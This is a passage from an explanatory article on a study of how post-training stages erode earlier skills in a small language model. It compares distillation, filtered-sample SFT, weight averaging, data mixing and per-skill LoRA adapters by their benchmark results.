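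The damage probably came more from SFT than from reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues took solutions that the model had written after the maths stage and checked whether later checkpoints still ranked the same token first at each position. On AIME problems, the maths model had been uncertain at roughly 5 per cent of positions. Agreement at those positions was 74 per cent after the search stage's SFT and the same after its reinforcement learning. It fell to 67 per cent after SFT for customer service and stayed there through the reinforcement learning that followed. At the other positions, agreement stayed above 99 per cent throughout.

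Multi-teacher distillation gave the best balance of the three methods that keep one set of weights. It used the checkpoints from the four stages as teachers and the final one as the student. It restored search to its earlier peak and recovered most of the lost maths score, with almost no change in IFEval. Customer service fell slightly, by about as much as scores vary between runs.

SFT on filtered samples recovered slightly more maths and search ability but lowered IFEval by 31 points. A quarter of the training mix came from a specialist that scored 86.2 on IFEval, so a lack of instruction data doesn't explain the loss. Another mix, with about 40 per cent from that specialist, reached only 54.0. Wang and colleagues point out that SFT changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning or distillation did. But filtered samples worked well for instruction-following in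 the MOPD comparison, so the loss may depend on the training settings or the samples.

The two mixes also show that equal shares for each skill are not always best. In the larger mix, customer service supplied 3.5 per cent of about 559,000 examples. When SFT started from the base model, giving every skill an equal share raised the average over all eleven tests from 37.5 to 40.7, though almost three-quarters of that improvement came from one test. When SFT started from the checkpoint that had been through all four stages, equal shares lowered the average from 43.3 to 42.3.

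Averaging weights was the weakest method overall. Giving one checkpoint more weight improved that checkpoint's skill but weakened the others. The exact scores may be unreliable, because what appears to be the same four-way average scored 39.0 on search in one evaluation and 10.3 in another.

Wang and colleagues got their best results by freezing the model from SFT on filtered samples and training a separate small LoRA add-on for each skill with reinforcement learning, so that learning one skill cannot overwrite another. A program chooses the add-on based on the available tools and other signs of the task. This method restored the IFEval score to 85.0. The researchers did not test requests that need two add-ons at once, such as a customer-service conversation with strict formatting rules. The study used only one small model and one order of training stages.

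### What each method needs from the instruction-tuned checkpoint

Data mixing and joint SFT–DPO training depend on the instruction data more than on the checkpoint. A company that fine-tunes someone else's assistant usually doesn't have that data, but it can save the assistant's responses before training and mix those in instead. Alibaba did this with reasoning responses Qwen3 had produced earlier, to preserve the model's reasoning ability in a later round of SFT.

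Averaging needs the saved weights, and it works only if the later stage has not moved the weights so far that the averaged model performs badly. In SFT-as-context, a checkpoint writes every final answer, so it must be good enough to do this, and the developer has to keep running it for as long as the fine-tuned model is in use. A checkpoint that follows ordinary instructions well may still fail at this, as the 7-billion-parameter assistant did when it returned only boxed answers.

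MOPD requires the most from instruction-tuning because the student and every specialist start from the same checkpoint. That checkpoint must be capable enough in each domain to succeed sometimes during reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on search without SFT first, the model made frequent format errors and more of its responses ran past the length limit. A checkpoint could have a high average score after instruction-tuning and still be too weak in one domain, and the specialist for that domain would then have little to teach the student.
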